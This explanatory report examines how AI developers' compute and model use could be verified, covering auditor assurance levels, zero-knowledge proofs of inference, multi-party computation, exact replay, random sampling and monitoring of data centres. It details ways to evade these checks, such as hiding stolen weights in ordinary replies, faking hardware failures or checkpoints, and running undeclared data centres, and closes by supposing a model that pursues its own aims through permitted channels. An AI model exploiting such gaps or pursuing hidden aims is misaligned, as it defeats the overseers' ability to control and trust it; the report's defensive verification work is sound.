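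| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months of partial access to models, records and staff | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years of full access and continuous monitoring | Compromised monitors or chips, and collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Access for several independent teams, short-notice inspections, and chips to test to destruction | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

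AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for all leading AI systems, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An AAL-2 auditor would already confirm that the tested model is the deployed one, which is what the regulator in the running example wants to know. At AAL-3, the result depends on at least one auditor being honest and competent, much as a cross-check depends on at least one trusted computing base being sound. At AAL-4, the teams must share no dependencies, for the same reason that the computing bases should not share a flaw.

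Only AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough for an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered it infeasible with existing methods. They thought it might be possible by late 2027 if large investments began soon, and that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027, but they called both dates uncertain. The lead author works for AVERI, the auditor in the Gemini pilot. Because AVERI has an interest in promoting audits, the paper's assessment of what auditors can't yet do is more credible.

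A competent auditor may still go easy on a client in the hope of getting more work, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

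The AI industry's small size makes some of the usual safeguards for auditor independence hard to apply. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. An auditor that worked only for six leading AI companies, in equal shares, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Many qualified experts also own shares in these companies. Brundage and colleagues would let them work as subcontractors if they disclosed their holdings.

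Somebody also has to check the auditors. The proposed model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. An equivalent for AI could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, to prevent any one government from controlling it.

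This could work for companies in friendly countries, but rival powers would find it much harder to agree on a neutral body. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* cites the difficulty of finding an auditor that everyone trusts as a reason to build verification into hardware. The brief, which represents the views of independent scientists rather than the UN, also describes a more modest role for an international body, which would not need to see any model weights. Developers would notify the body or their own government before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check for the notification before granting access.

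An international body could also judge whether each country's own regulators enforce the agreed rules, as happens in civil aviation, instead of inspecting AI systems itself. Harack and colleagues compare this indirect approach with direct verification. Provers would probably prefer the indirect approach because it keeps foreigners away from their secrets. But verifiers would get less reliable information, and the approach would be nearly useless if the suspected cheater is the government that runs the regulator. Alternatively, the parties could start with third-party inspectors and gradually replace them with the rival's own inspectors as confidence grows.

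Supplying a third base to rival powers is even harder, because a neutral country would need processors that neither power's companies made. If it buys its processors from American or Chinese companies, the third base has a separate operator but shares a supply chain with one of the other two. One government could then order its chip companies to sabotage two of the three bases, so the 0.25% figure would no longer hold.

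Rivals that can't agree on one third party could each choose their own, as opposing sides often do when they appoint arbitrators. With four bases and a unanimity rule, a cheating prover would have to fool the other three. Even with help from the third party it chose, the prover would still have to get past the verifier's base and the base of the third party the verifier chose, so its chance of a false clean verdict would be at most 0.25%. An honest prover, however, would have three foreign machines reading its secrets instead of two. At 5% each, the chance that at least one would try to leak them would be 14.3%.

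## Can cryptographic proof replace trusted hardware?

A neutral country struggles to supply a third trusted computing base because it has to buy its chips from somebody. A cryptographic proof removes the need for that base. The developer runs its model on its own machines and sends the regulator a proof of the result, which the regulator checks on an ordinary computer. If the mathematics holds, no chip can produce a valid proof of a false result, so it doesn't matter who made the developer's chips or whether the developer has tampered with them.

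Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. It convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

### How a proof of an AI computation works

The parties first agree on a circuit F, a public list of every arithmetic step that the model performs. The developer then publishes a commitment to its weights, W. When the model answers a prompt x with a reply y, using a random seed r to choose among likely words, the developer attaches a proof that

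y = F(W, x, r)

for the same W that it committed to. The verifier knows the circuit, the commitment, the prompt and the reply, but never sees the weights. The developer can keep the prompt private too, by putting a commitment in its place.

A proof's usefulness depends partly on small details of the statement being proved. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai in which the seed depends on a number that the client picks, so the provider can't choose a seed that suits it. The statement also includes the rule for when a reply ends. Without that rule, a provider could cut an answer short and still prove that the model had produced every word of it.

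Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, identify three building blocks. The first is a commitment that the prover can open at chosen positions without revealing the rest. The second is a lookup argument, which shows that each result of an awkward function, such as an exponential, appears in a public table. The third, sumcheck, is the main tool for proving matrix multiplication, because each entry of a matrix product is a long sum.

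Suppose the prover claims that g(a, b) = 2a + 3b + ab adds up to 11 over the four cases where a and b are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up over b only and sends the formula 5a + 3. The verifier tries a = 0 and a = 1 and gets 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 4. The formula gives 23, so g(4, b) should add up to 23 over the two values of b.
3. The prover sends g(4, b) = 7b + 8. The verifier checks that 8 + 15 = 23 and picks a random value for b, say 5.
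4. The formula gives 43. The verifier uses the commitment to check that g(4, 5) really is 43.

A prover that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula at the start. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula gives the wrong result for almost every value of a the verifier might pick. The error then carries through to the last step. Sable draws these random values from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, so the verifier can check a sum of 32,768 products in 15 rounds.

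In practice, the prover can avoid a live exchange by deriving each "random" pick from a hash of everything it has sent so far, and anyone can check the finished proof later. A dishonest prover can then retry in private, but by Solberg's analysis, a prover that made 2⁶⁰ attempts to forge a Sable proof would have at most a 2⁻⁴³ chance of success, or about one in nine trillion.

### Who relies on what

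With cryptographic proof, the developer no longer has to trust an enclave, a neutral host or the verifier's equipment with its weights. It relies on its own machines, its proving software and a proof system designed not to reveal the weights.

The regulator relies on its own computer, a checking program and some assumptions about hash functions or similar mathematics. It also needs the right commitment. In the running example, the commitment in the safety test's report must match the one used in the live service's proofs. Anyone else can run the same check, so a court or another treaty member doesn't have to trust the regulator's honesty, as it would with an alarm from the regulator's own monitor.

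The checking program is now the main part of the regulator's trusted computing base, and it can have bugs. For this reason, FlashProve, an open-source prototype that Anthropic introduced on 2 November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), has two checkers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one is a slow reference version written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The team proved that it accepts only statements covered by the theorem about the protocol's reliability. The other is a fast C++ version that has agreed with the Lean version on every test proof but has no such guarantee. Someone still has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express what the regulator wants to know. Rival governments could each write a checker from the published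 specification, which is far easier than each building a chip factory.

FlashProve's proving software has not been formally verified. A bug in it could expose the developer's weights, so a developer should examine it as carefully as the regulator examines the checker. A proof is also a large file of random-looking numbers, about 19 MB in FlashProve's case, so a spy who had altered the proving software could hide secrets in the proof. The short verdicts of a cross-check leave little room for hidden data.

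### What a proof costs

In 2024 a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens, according to Xia and colleagues. Sable can now prove that a 32-billion-parameter model has processed 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one newer GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM.

FlashProve handles a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. On one H100, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second while working on 24 requests at once. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. The company Attestable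 reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model but has not published its code.

The table shows what $1,000 a day would buy if every GPU cost $2.50 an hour, which is roughly the price Sable's figures imply. An H100 may cost more.

| System | Model | Tokens per proof | Proofs per GPU per day | Proofs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 108 | 1,800 |
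| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 | 934 | 15,600 |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters (17 billion in use) | 1,024 | 9,300 | 155,000 |

The FlashProve figure needs a caveat because, as Solberg notes, each proof by default checks only one token, the model's top choice given the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of the reply by a looser standard. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this setting causes no measurable loss of speed.

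Proving every request is still impractical for a large service. FlashProve needs about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to read the same prompt. The real ratio would be lower, because writing a reply takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt. At the 72-fold rate, a developer that used an extra 1% of its computing on proofs could cover about one request in 7,200.

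That is enough for spot checks. At Cankaya's estimate of 17 billion requests a day, it would allow about 2.4 million proofs, and the 3,200 random challenges in the cross-check example would cost about $205 at Sable's price. Proofs are also quick to check. Checking a FlashProve proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, and checking a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens takes 19 seconds on a single core, although the file is 135 MiB.

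Proofs of training are much further behind. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the best figures Xia and colleagues list are for fine-tuning a small add-on while the rest of the model stays fixed. One step takes two to four minutes to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself takes to run. If the same ratio applied to a $100 million training run, the proof would cost about $100 billion.

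*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that the finished model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs the auditor chooses, which avoids most of the computation needed to prove the training process itself. The computation required doesn't grow with the length of training. The paper estimates 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model by adding up results from separate tests of each operation on artificial data. The proof couldn't be used to enforce a limit on training compute because it doesn't cover how the developer produced the model. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) mentions two groups trying to extend proofs to the amount of computation used in training.

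### Integers and rounding

AI chips work with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first and then the 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs change the order of additions depending on how many requests they handle at once, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

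A proof needs the computation to have one correct answer, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a slightly different version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg found that Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and that its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. For two other models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on the MMLU test.

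FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit model at about 7% to 9% of positions. At 7%, if the differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match at every position. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. An honest developer serving the original model would therefore fail the strict check nearly every time.

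The developer can solve this by serving the whole-number model to its customers, with some loss of accuracy and speed. Sable's model writes 79% as fast as a common 8-bit version when it handles 32 requests at once. The auditor must then test the whole-number model as well; otherwise the proofs would tie the public service to an untested model.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's project and not Anthropic's, instead lets the provider keep its ordinary floating-point software. The provider records intermediate results, then proves that randomly selected steps fall within the rounding error the hardware should produce. The guarantee is looser, since at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. The method is also slow for now, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

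Song gives another reason to avoid whole-number substitutes. If an honest provider sometimes can't produce a proof because the two versions disagree, each failure depends on the model's hidden calculations and reveals a little about them.

### What a proof can still give away

FlashProve hides a model's weights from the verifier but reveals its architecture, such as the number and width of its layers, because the circuit is public. Song has left full concealment for later work. An enclave can hide both the weights and the architecture. Some developers treat architectural details as trade secrets, and a rival government would want them.

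Sable doesn't hide the weights either. Each proof reveals a few encoded pieces of them at random positions, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct the whole model. One GPU would produce that many in about 20 days for roughly $1,200. Solberg therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve masks what it reveals, but after about 16 million requests the developer must spend another 39 minutes making a new commitment. Anthropic also warns that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights, according to Infobae.

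Some proof systems require a trusted setup, which introduces a different weakness. Before anyone can make a proof, somebody has to generate public parameters from a secret random number and then destroy the number. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs that pass verification. If the developer ran the setup alone, the regulator would have to trust that the developer had destroyed the number.

A prover and a rival verifier can run the setup together, each contributing a secret number, so that forging a proof would require both numbers. A verifier that destroyed its own number would then be safe from forgery even if the prover kept its number, but a third party would have to trust that the two hadn't colluded. Newer systems avoid this problem. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a system that needs no trusted setup, and the same is true of Sable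 and FlashProve, which build their commitments from hash functions.

### Why the data centre still needs monitors

A valid proof shows that a particular computation gives a particular result but, as Song states explicitly, not which GPU ran which computation. A state could produce valid proofs for every request it declared while half its chips trained a forbidden model that it never committed to.

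Allen and colleagues describe the same limit for data that a program fetches from outside. A trusted computer can guarantee that a weather report came from a named website, but not that the report is accurate. A proof about a data centre's log likewise can't show that the log is complete.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "plan B" for one part of the system, the evaluation of evidence. The prover would no longer bring its weights and records into the sealed auditing room. When the verifier challenged a hash, the prover would use its own machines to prove that the hashed traffic came from an approved model. The system would still need the guards, taps and cable inspections.

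This would remove the part of the plan that a prover has most reason to fear. It would also discourage cheating before the technology is ready. Because commitments last, a state that hides a violation today must expect that the verifier could demand a proof about the same records years later.

Recomputing the tap's hash inside the proof should be practical. Sable can prove a step of a standard hash function in 2.8 microseconds, or about 0.04 seconds per megabyte, though Solberg has not yet measured the overhead of committing to the intermediate values. Rounding is a bigger obstacle. The taps would record the replies that the data centre actually sent, so an exact proof would fail unless the data centre served the whole-number model.

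### When both sides have secrets

The developer has to run the auditor's test to prove its model's score, so it sees the questions. A zero-knowledge proof protects the prover's secrets from the verifier, but not the reverse. The auditor could withhold the questions until the developer has committed to its weights, but the test would then be unreliable for the next model because the developer would already have the questions.

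Secure multi-party computation lets a developer and an auditor calculate a score together without either seeing the other's input. In a common version, each party splits every secret number into random pieces that add up to it. To hide a weight of 25, the developer might keep 90 and give the auditor −65. Each party can add its pieces alone, but the two must exchange messages to multiply hidden numbers. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each token, so running one this way requires a lot of communication. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes a large part of the method's overhead to this communication.

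| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer relies on, for secrecy | The chip vendor and the host | Its own machines and proving software | Its own machines and the protocol |
| Regulator or auditor relies on, for a true result | The chip vendor and the host | Its own checker and the mathematics | Its own machines and the protocol |
| Auditor can hide its questions from the developer | Yes | No | Yes |
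| An outsider can check the result later | Yes, if it trusts the vendor and the host | Yes | Not without an added proof |
| Main cost | Less than 5% extra time on an H100 | Dozens of times the original computation | Heavy traffic between the parties |

The simplest multi-party computation protocols assume that everyone follows the rules, so parties who don't trust each other need a version that detects deviations. Even then, as with a proof, the developer could enter the weights of a safer model than the one it serves.

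The methods can be combined. The auditor could run its secret test once, in an enclave or by multi-party computation, with the developer's commitment included in the calculation. The developer could then regularly use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the public service still runs the model that passed. If the test ran in an enclave, the regulator would have to trust the chip vendor for the test but not for the later proofs.

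## What can trusted bases not prove even when they work?

Suppose every trusted computing base works as its owner hopes. No chip contains a Trojan, nobody has stolen a signing key, and every proof and cross-check is sound. The regulator in the running example would then have a true record of what the monitored servers computed, but would still know nothing about servers that nobody had connected to a monitor. A base can provide evidence only about the machines it monitors.

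Baker and colleagues distinguish checking a prover's declared computing from looking for undeclared computing. They split each task into two questions.

| Question | What sound bases contribute | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the declared computations happen as described? | Attestation, replay or proofs | False records that the verifier's sample misses |
| Do the declared models and uses follow the rules? | Tests that nobody has altered | Whether the tests and rules capture the danger |
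| Did the known data centres do anything else? | Traffic records and measurements of capacity | Work small enough to fit within the measurement error |
| Are there data centres that nobody declared? | Almost nothing | Whatever chip tracking, intelligence and informants miss |

A prover that wants to hide a violation will choose the question on which it is least likely to be caught, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest answer. Suppose the chances of detection for the four questions are 96%, 90%, 80% and 30%. Raising the first from 96% to 99.9% would do almost nothing to deter a prover that can build a hidden data centre. The exception is that a prover could break the agreement a little in several places at once, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each question below the limit for the agreement as a whole.

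### Computing that nobody declared

A known data centre may have spare capacity that could be used for undeclared work. To detect this, Baker and colleagues propose measuring how much power the chips draw and comparing it with what the declared work should need. Undeclared work would also make the declared work look unnecessarily slow. How much undeclared work could go unnoticed depends on the error in the estimate. If a site has 200,000 GPUs and the estimate could be off by 5%, up to 10,000 GPUs could be doing undeclared work. That error would be too large to rule out large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as a few thousand high-end chips running for several months. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings falsely indicate AI training.

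*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests testing a machine's memory as well. The verifier fills all the spare memory with random data and demands pieces of it at short notice. A server that had used the space for something else would have to fetch the data from another machine, which takes one or two microseconds instead of about a tenth of a microsecond. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's this way.

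Hidden data centres are a harder problem. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. An inspectorate that accounted for 99% of them would still miss nearly 40,000, enough for several large clusters. A reader of Cankaya's draft pointed out that the scheme therefore needs chip tracking that both sides trust. Cankaya agreed that the problem is very important but left it out of scope, and expects its solutions to be more political than technical.

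Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use equipment (security features in the AI chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters), and three use people (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence). The equipment layers still need someone to trace chips from the factory onwards. The people-based layers could start with little preparation, and they apply to hidden sites as well as declared ones.

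The chance that whistleblowers will expose a secret data centre is hard to estimate. If 100 people know about the data centre and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. But a government can pick loyal staff and threaten all of them at once, so their decisions won't be independent.

A domestic regulator has an easier job because it can demand invoices, electricity bills and customs records, and Ansari rates the billing data that cloud companies already collect as usable today. For treaties, Ansari finds that the most useful mechanisms, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of training, are also the least mature.

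### What a random sample can rule out

For declared computing, the verifier usually checks a random sample of records. Let p be the share of records that the prover has misreported. One random check misses the problem with probability 1 − p. If the verifier makes k independent checks, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

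With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this gives the 96% from the cross-check example.

The formula doesn't include the total number of records. If one record in 1,000 is false, a service with a million records has 1,000 false ones and a service with 17 billion has 17 million, but each random pick has the same one in 1,000 chance of landing on a false record. The computation needed for checking therefore stays the same as the data centre grows. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) calculates that rerunning 3,200 requests of average length would need the arithmetic capacity of about three server processors for a day. Imitating a GPU's rounding on those processors would raise that to 30 or more.

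Because the sample size does not grow with the number of records, sampling is weak against rare violations. If all 3,200 checks come back clean, the verifier can be 95% confident that the prover misreported less than about 0.094% of records. For a service that handles 17 billion requests a day, that still allows almost 16 million false records. A single false record would have about a one in 5 million chance of turning up in the sample, and the verifier would have to check 95% of all records to have a 95% chance of finding it.

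A violation is more likely to be caught the longer it continues. If a prover misreports one record in a million and the verifier checks 3,200 records every day, the chance of catching it rises from 0.3% on the first day to 69% over a year. This is little use if the harm is done in an afternoon, for example by moving a forbidden model out of the building once. For acts like that, the verifier should check every record of the relevant kind, such as every transfer big enough to contain a model, instead of a sample. The prover's manifest could help identify those records, but the manifest is also a claim that somebody has to check.

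The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If a check detects one only half the time, the 96% falls to 80%. How reliably a check can detect false records depends on how exactly the verifier can repeat the computation.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different replies to the same prompt sent 1,000 times. The differences came from the same rounding errors that complicate cryptographic proofs. Deliberate randomness wasn't the cause, because the software was set to choose the most likely word every time.

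Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as explaining that an AI model's results vary mainly with the batch size, the number of requests that a server handles together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adds that a different batch size changes how the software splits long sums into blocks. Many engineers had assumed instead that chips add numbers in a random order because thousands of parallel calculations finish at unpredictable times. The result looks random to a user, who can't see the batch size, but a verifier that knew the batch size could reproduce it.

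Cankaya tested this on standard software and found that repeated runs matched in every bit when the conditions were the same. The prover has to record five things:

- the model of GPU, which fixes how the hardware adds small groups of numbers
- the exact weights, in the compressed form that the service uses
- how the work is divided among GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom routines
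- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while the service is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The verifier also needs the random seed and settings that the service used to choose words. The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference in any of Cankaya's experiments, so the verifier needn't see them. Software versions matter a lot, since one major update changed the model's intermediate results by 1% to 5%.

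Some routines give unpredictable results because they let parallel calculations add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this only in certain routines for heavily compressed models. With one of them, an 8-billion-parameter model gave different results on repeated runs, but its results became repeatable when Cankaya switched to another routine.

### Exact replay and its alternatives

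A verifier that distrusts Nvidia may not want to check Nvidia's chips with more Nvidia chips. Cankaya therefore wrote a program that imitates four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor, using a 4 GB table of how the hardware rounds one function. In a test on part of a 4-billion-parameter model, the program matched about 71 million intermediate numbers without error. Each side could run such a program on processors from its own suppliers.

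Exact replay can also expose a prover that misreports its hardware, software or batch size, because rounding errors depend on all three and the final digits will often be wrong. However, the program has only reproduced a small model of the simpler "dense" kind. Most leading models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. Cankaya expects the method to extend to these models because they use the same basic operations.

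Other researchers have taken different routes to the same goal.

| Approach | What it has achieved | Price or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Record the conditions and replay exactly (Cankaya) | Every bit matches on four types of GPU | Tested on a small model, with slow emulation |
| Compare statistically (Karvonen and colleagues) | Detects a model compressed to 4 bits within 300 tokens | Tolerates small differences |
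| Fix the order of additions on all hardware (Verde) | Every bit matches across different GPUs, for training as well | About 60% extra time for a 1-billion-parameter model |
| Make results independent of batch size (Thinking Machines Lab) | The same answer however busy the server is | About 20% lower throughput |

The statistical method is the easiest to adopt. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished reply through its own copy of the model and checks whether that copy would have picked the same tokens with the same random seed. More than 98% of tokens match exactly. Checking a reply is several times faster than writing it because the verifier can process the whole reply at once. The method works less well when honest servers use several types of GPU, because the verifier then has to accept a wider range of results. Karvonen and colleagues expect such checks to remain necessary for services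 with varied equipment.

The third approach, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), would also help when two parties' bases disagree about a long computation. Each base supplies hashes of its intermediate results, and a referee finds the first training step where the hashes differ, then the first operation within that step. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. If one of the two bases is honest, the referee will identify it. The referee has to see the inputs to the disputed operation, which may include some of the weights, so in an AI audit it would have to work inside the sealed room.

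The Chinese developer DeepSeek has already made its V4 model's results independent of batch size, and reports little loss of speed. This makes replay simpler, but Cankaya points out that the results then no longer contain evidence about the batch size. A verifier that wanted to know how much other work a server was doing would have to measure it some other way. An agreement could instead require software whose rounding reveals whatever the rules cover.

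### Training and whole software stacks

A reader of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that exact replay demands much more than the draft implies. All the software must behave predictably at once, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler and the supply of training data. Vendors keep much of this code secret, and any update could break the match. The burden would fall on both honest and dishonest work and push both onto unmonitored computers.

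Cankaya replied that the common software for running models already gives repeatable results. Developers also want repeatability because it makes training more stable. The reader conceded the point about running models but not about training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones and a sample can't be rechecked with little computation.

Training is harder to verify. Cankaya's paper covers only running models, and notes that standard training software uses some of the unpredictable routines. Predictable substitutes exist, and Verde reproduced the training of a small model exactly. At Verde's 60% overhead, a $100 million training run would cost $160 million. That is a large added cost, though far less than a full cryptographic proof of the run would cost. The estimate extrapolates from a 1-billion-parameter model on one GPU to a run that might use tens of thousands of GPUs.

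A verifier can check training by sampling if the prover saves its progress along the way. Suppose the prover commits to 1,000 checkpoints, each containing the weights and the other numbers needed to resume. The verifier can pick 30 of the segments between them and rerun each from its starting checkpoint, which takes 3% of the original run's compute. If the prover lied about a tenth of the segments, the verifier has a 96% chance of noticing. If it lied about only one, the chance is 3%, and one segment might be enough to add forbidden data. Baker and colleagues also warn that a prover may be able to fake checkpoints from a run that never happened, and that the verifier needs further tests to detect this.

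Cankaya would start by verifying how models are run, and would audit finished models until training can be verified too. I think that is the right order, but it means an early agreement couldn't guarantee much about how a model was made.

### What can leave inside ordinary replies

A monitored data centre has to send replies to its users, and a dishonest operator could try to hide information in the wording of those replies. This could let the results of undeclared work leave through a fully monitored cable. If replay tolerates small differences, some room to hide information remains.

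In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), replay reduced that room to less than 0.5% of the maximum for one model. The model has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so each token could carry at most log₂ 152,000, or about 17 bits. Replay therefore left less than 0.1 bits per token.

Cankaya and colleagues apply this figure to a data centre with 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

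0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40 million bits per second.

At 40 Mbit/s, stealing a 1 TB model would take about 2.3 days. Rinberg and colleagues are more optimistic, estimating that their method would stretch a one-day theft to more than 200 days, mainly because they assume far less traffic. Cankaya's group assumes that every GPU is always busy and that the operator controls every reply, so 40 Mbit/s is a worst case.

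More recent work doesn't remove the problem. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens failed to match on replay even when the server was honest. Their monitor adds up evidence over many replies, with about a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. It caught every simulated attacker that didn't know the random seeds, typically within 6 to 14 replies. But an operator would know its own seeds, and when attackers knew the seeds, the monitor missed some leaks of about 0.03 bits per token over 250 replies. In the large data centre, that would be 12 Mbit/s, or 1 TB in about eight days.

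Exact replay would shrink the channel. An honest reply would always match, so any mismatch would need an explanation, and the operator could hide data only in replies that the verifier didn't check. If the operator altered one reply in a million and every token in those replies carried the full 17 bits, it could leak at most about 73 MB a day, compared with 432 GB a day at 40 Mbit/s. At that rate, leaking a 1 TB model would take 37 years, and daily checks would almost certainly expose the operator long before then.

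Small secrets could still leak, because 73 MB easily holds a 256-bit encryption key or the answer to a scientific question that a forbidden model has worked on for a month. Faked hardware failures could also carry information. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 failures a day in a data centre of this size, and calculate that faked ones could carry up to about 1,200 bits a day. The verifier can watch for a suspicious failure rate, but it can't demand that nothing ever breaks. The group also places no limit on information hidden in messages going into the data centre.

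### Walls, cables and people

The calculations above assume that information can leave only through the monitored cables. Cankaya and colleagues rely on physical security to ensure this, and note that radio signals, power lines and even heat could also carry information out.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls for continuous monitoring of everyone who enters, the equipment they touch, the cables to the monitors, the outer perimeter, and any unusual radio signals or sounds. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep hidden signals below a few kilobits per second but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a 1 TB model would take about 250 years to leak, but thousands of pages of text could get out every day. The limit therefore prevents the theft of large models and datasets but doesn't stop a cheater that needs only short answers.

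Radio and power lines deserve the most attention because they can carry the most data. Shielded rooms and filtered power supplies exist for protecting government secrets, but manufacturers assemble and test the best power filters mostly by hand. An agreement covering many data centres would need cheaper versions in large numbers. Cankaya wants all the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

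Installation is a separate weak point. If workers leave one cable unmonitored during installation, the record will be incomplete even if every later hash is correct. Cankaya's draft assumes that the system has already been installed correctly, and lists the secure installation of the taps and their power supply as open questions. The verifier would have to watch the construction, or inspect the site closely afterwards, before relying on the record.

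Training across several sites would extend the perimeter further, to the links between data centres, which carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to guard. One reader of the draft suggested requiring the hashes of data leaving one site to match those of data arriving at another. Cankaya thinks random sampling of the links might also work, but expects most training runs to fit inside a single site.

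Inspectors are a risk to both sides, because a prover could bribe or deceive them and a verifier could send spies as inspectors. Cankaya suggests that the prover require teams from diverse backgrounds whose members watch one another. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the host country stay with the inspectors throughout a visit. Both precautions rely on people, so work on chips cannot replace them.

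### What a true record leaves undecided

If the verifier knows about every data centre, no information leaks out, and replayed computations match the originals bit for bit, it can be confident about which model ran, what inputs it received and what outputs it produced. Someone still has to decide whether the model is safe and whether the rules allowed the use.

Baker and colleagues warn that a rule can be perfectly verifiable and still miss its purpose. A limit on training computation, for example, could become outdated even if computation were measured perfectly. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Ansari, the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace it would grow 64-fold in three years, so a fixed limit would soon cover many models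 that were no longer at the frontier. More efficient training methods would also allow a dangerous model to stay below the limit.

Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness. A genuine score, such as the Cambridge audit's score for summarising news, can be weak evidence about danger, and a model may not show everything it can do when tested. A leading model might also be dangerous even when only a few people use it, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, though they focus on activities that need thousands of chips.

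The model could also be the adversary. A commenter on Cankaya's draft describes an honest operator whose AI system pursues its own aims through permitted channels. The hashes and the replay would both match, because the model did produce those outputs. Fines and lost access deter companies and governments that care about the consequences, but may not deter a model that is indifferent to them.

Whether a use of a model is permitted can depend on facts that no computer recorded. Suppose two people ask an approved model how a toxin would spread through a city's water supply. One works for the water company and the other is planning an attack. The prompts, replies and intermediate numbers could all be identical, so replaying the computation would give the same result for both.
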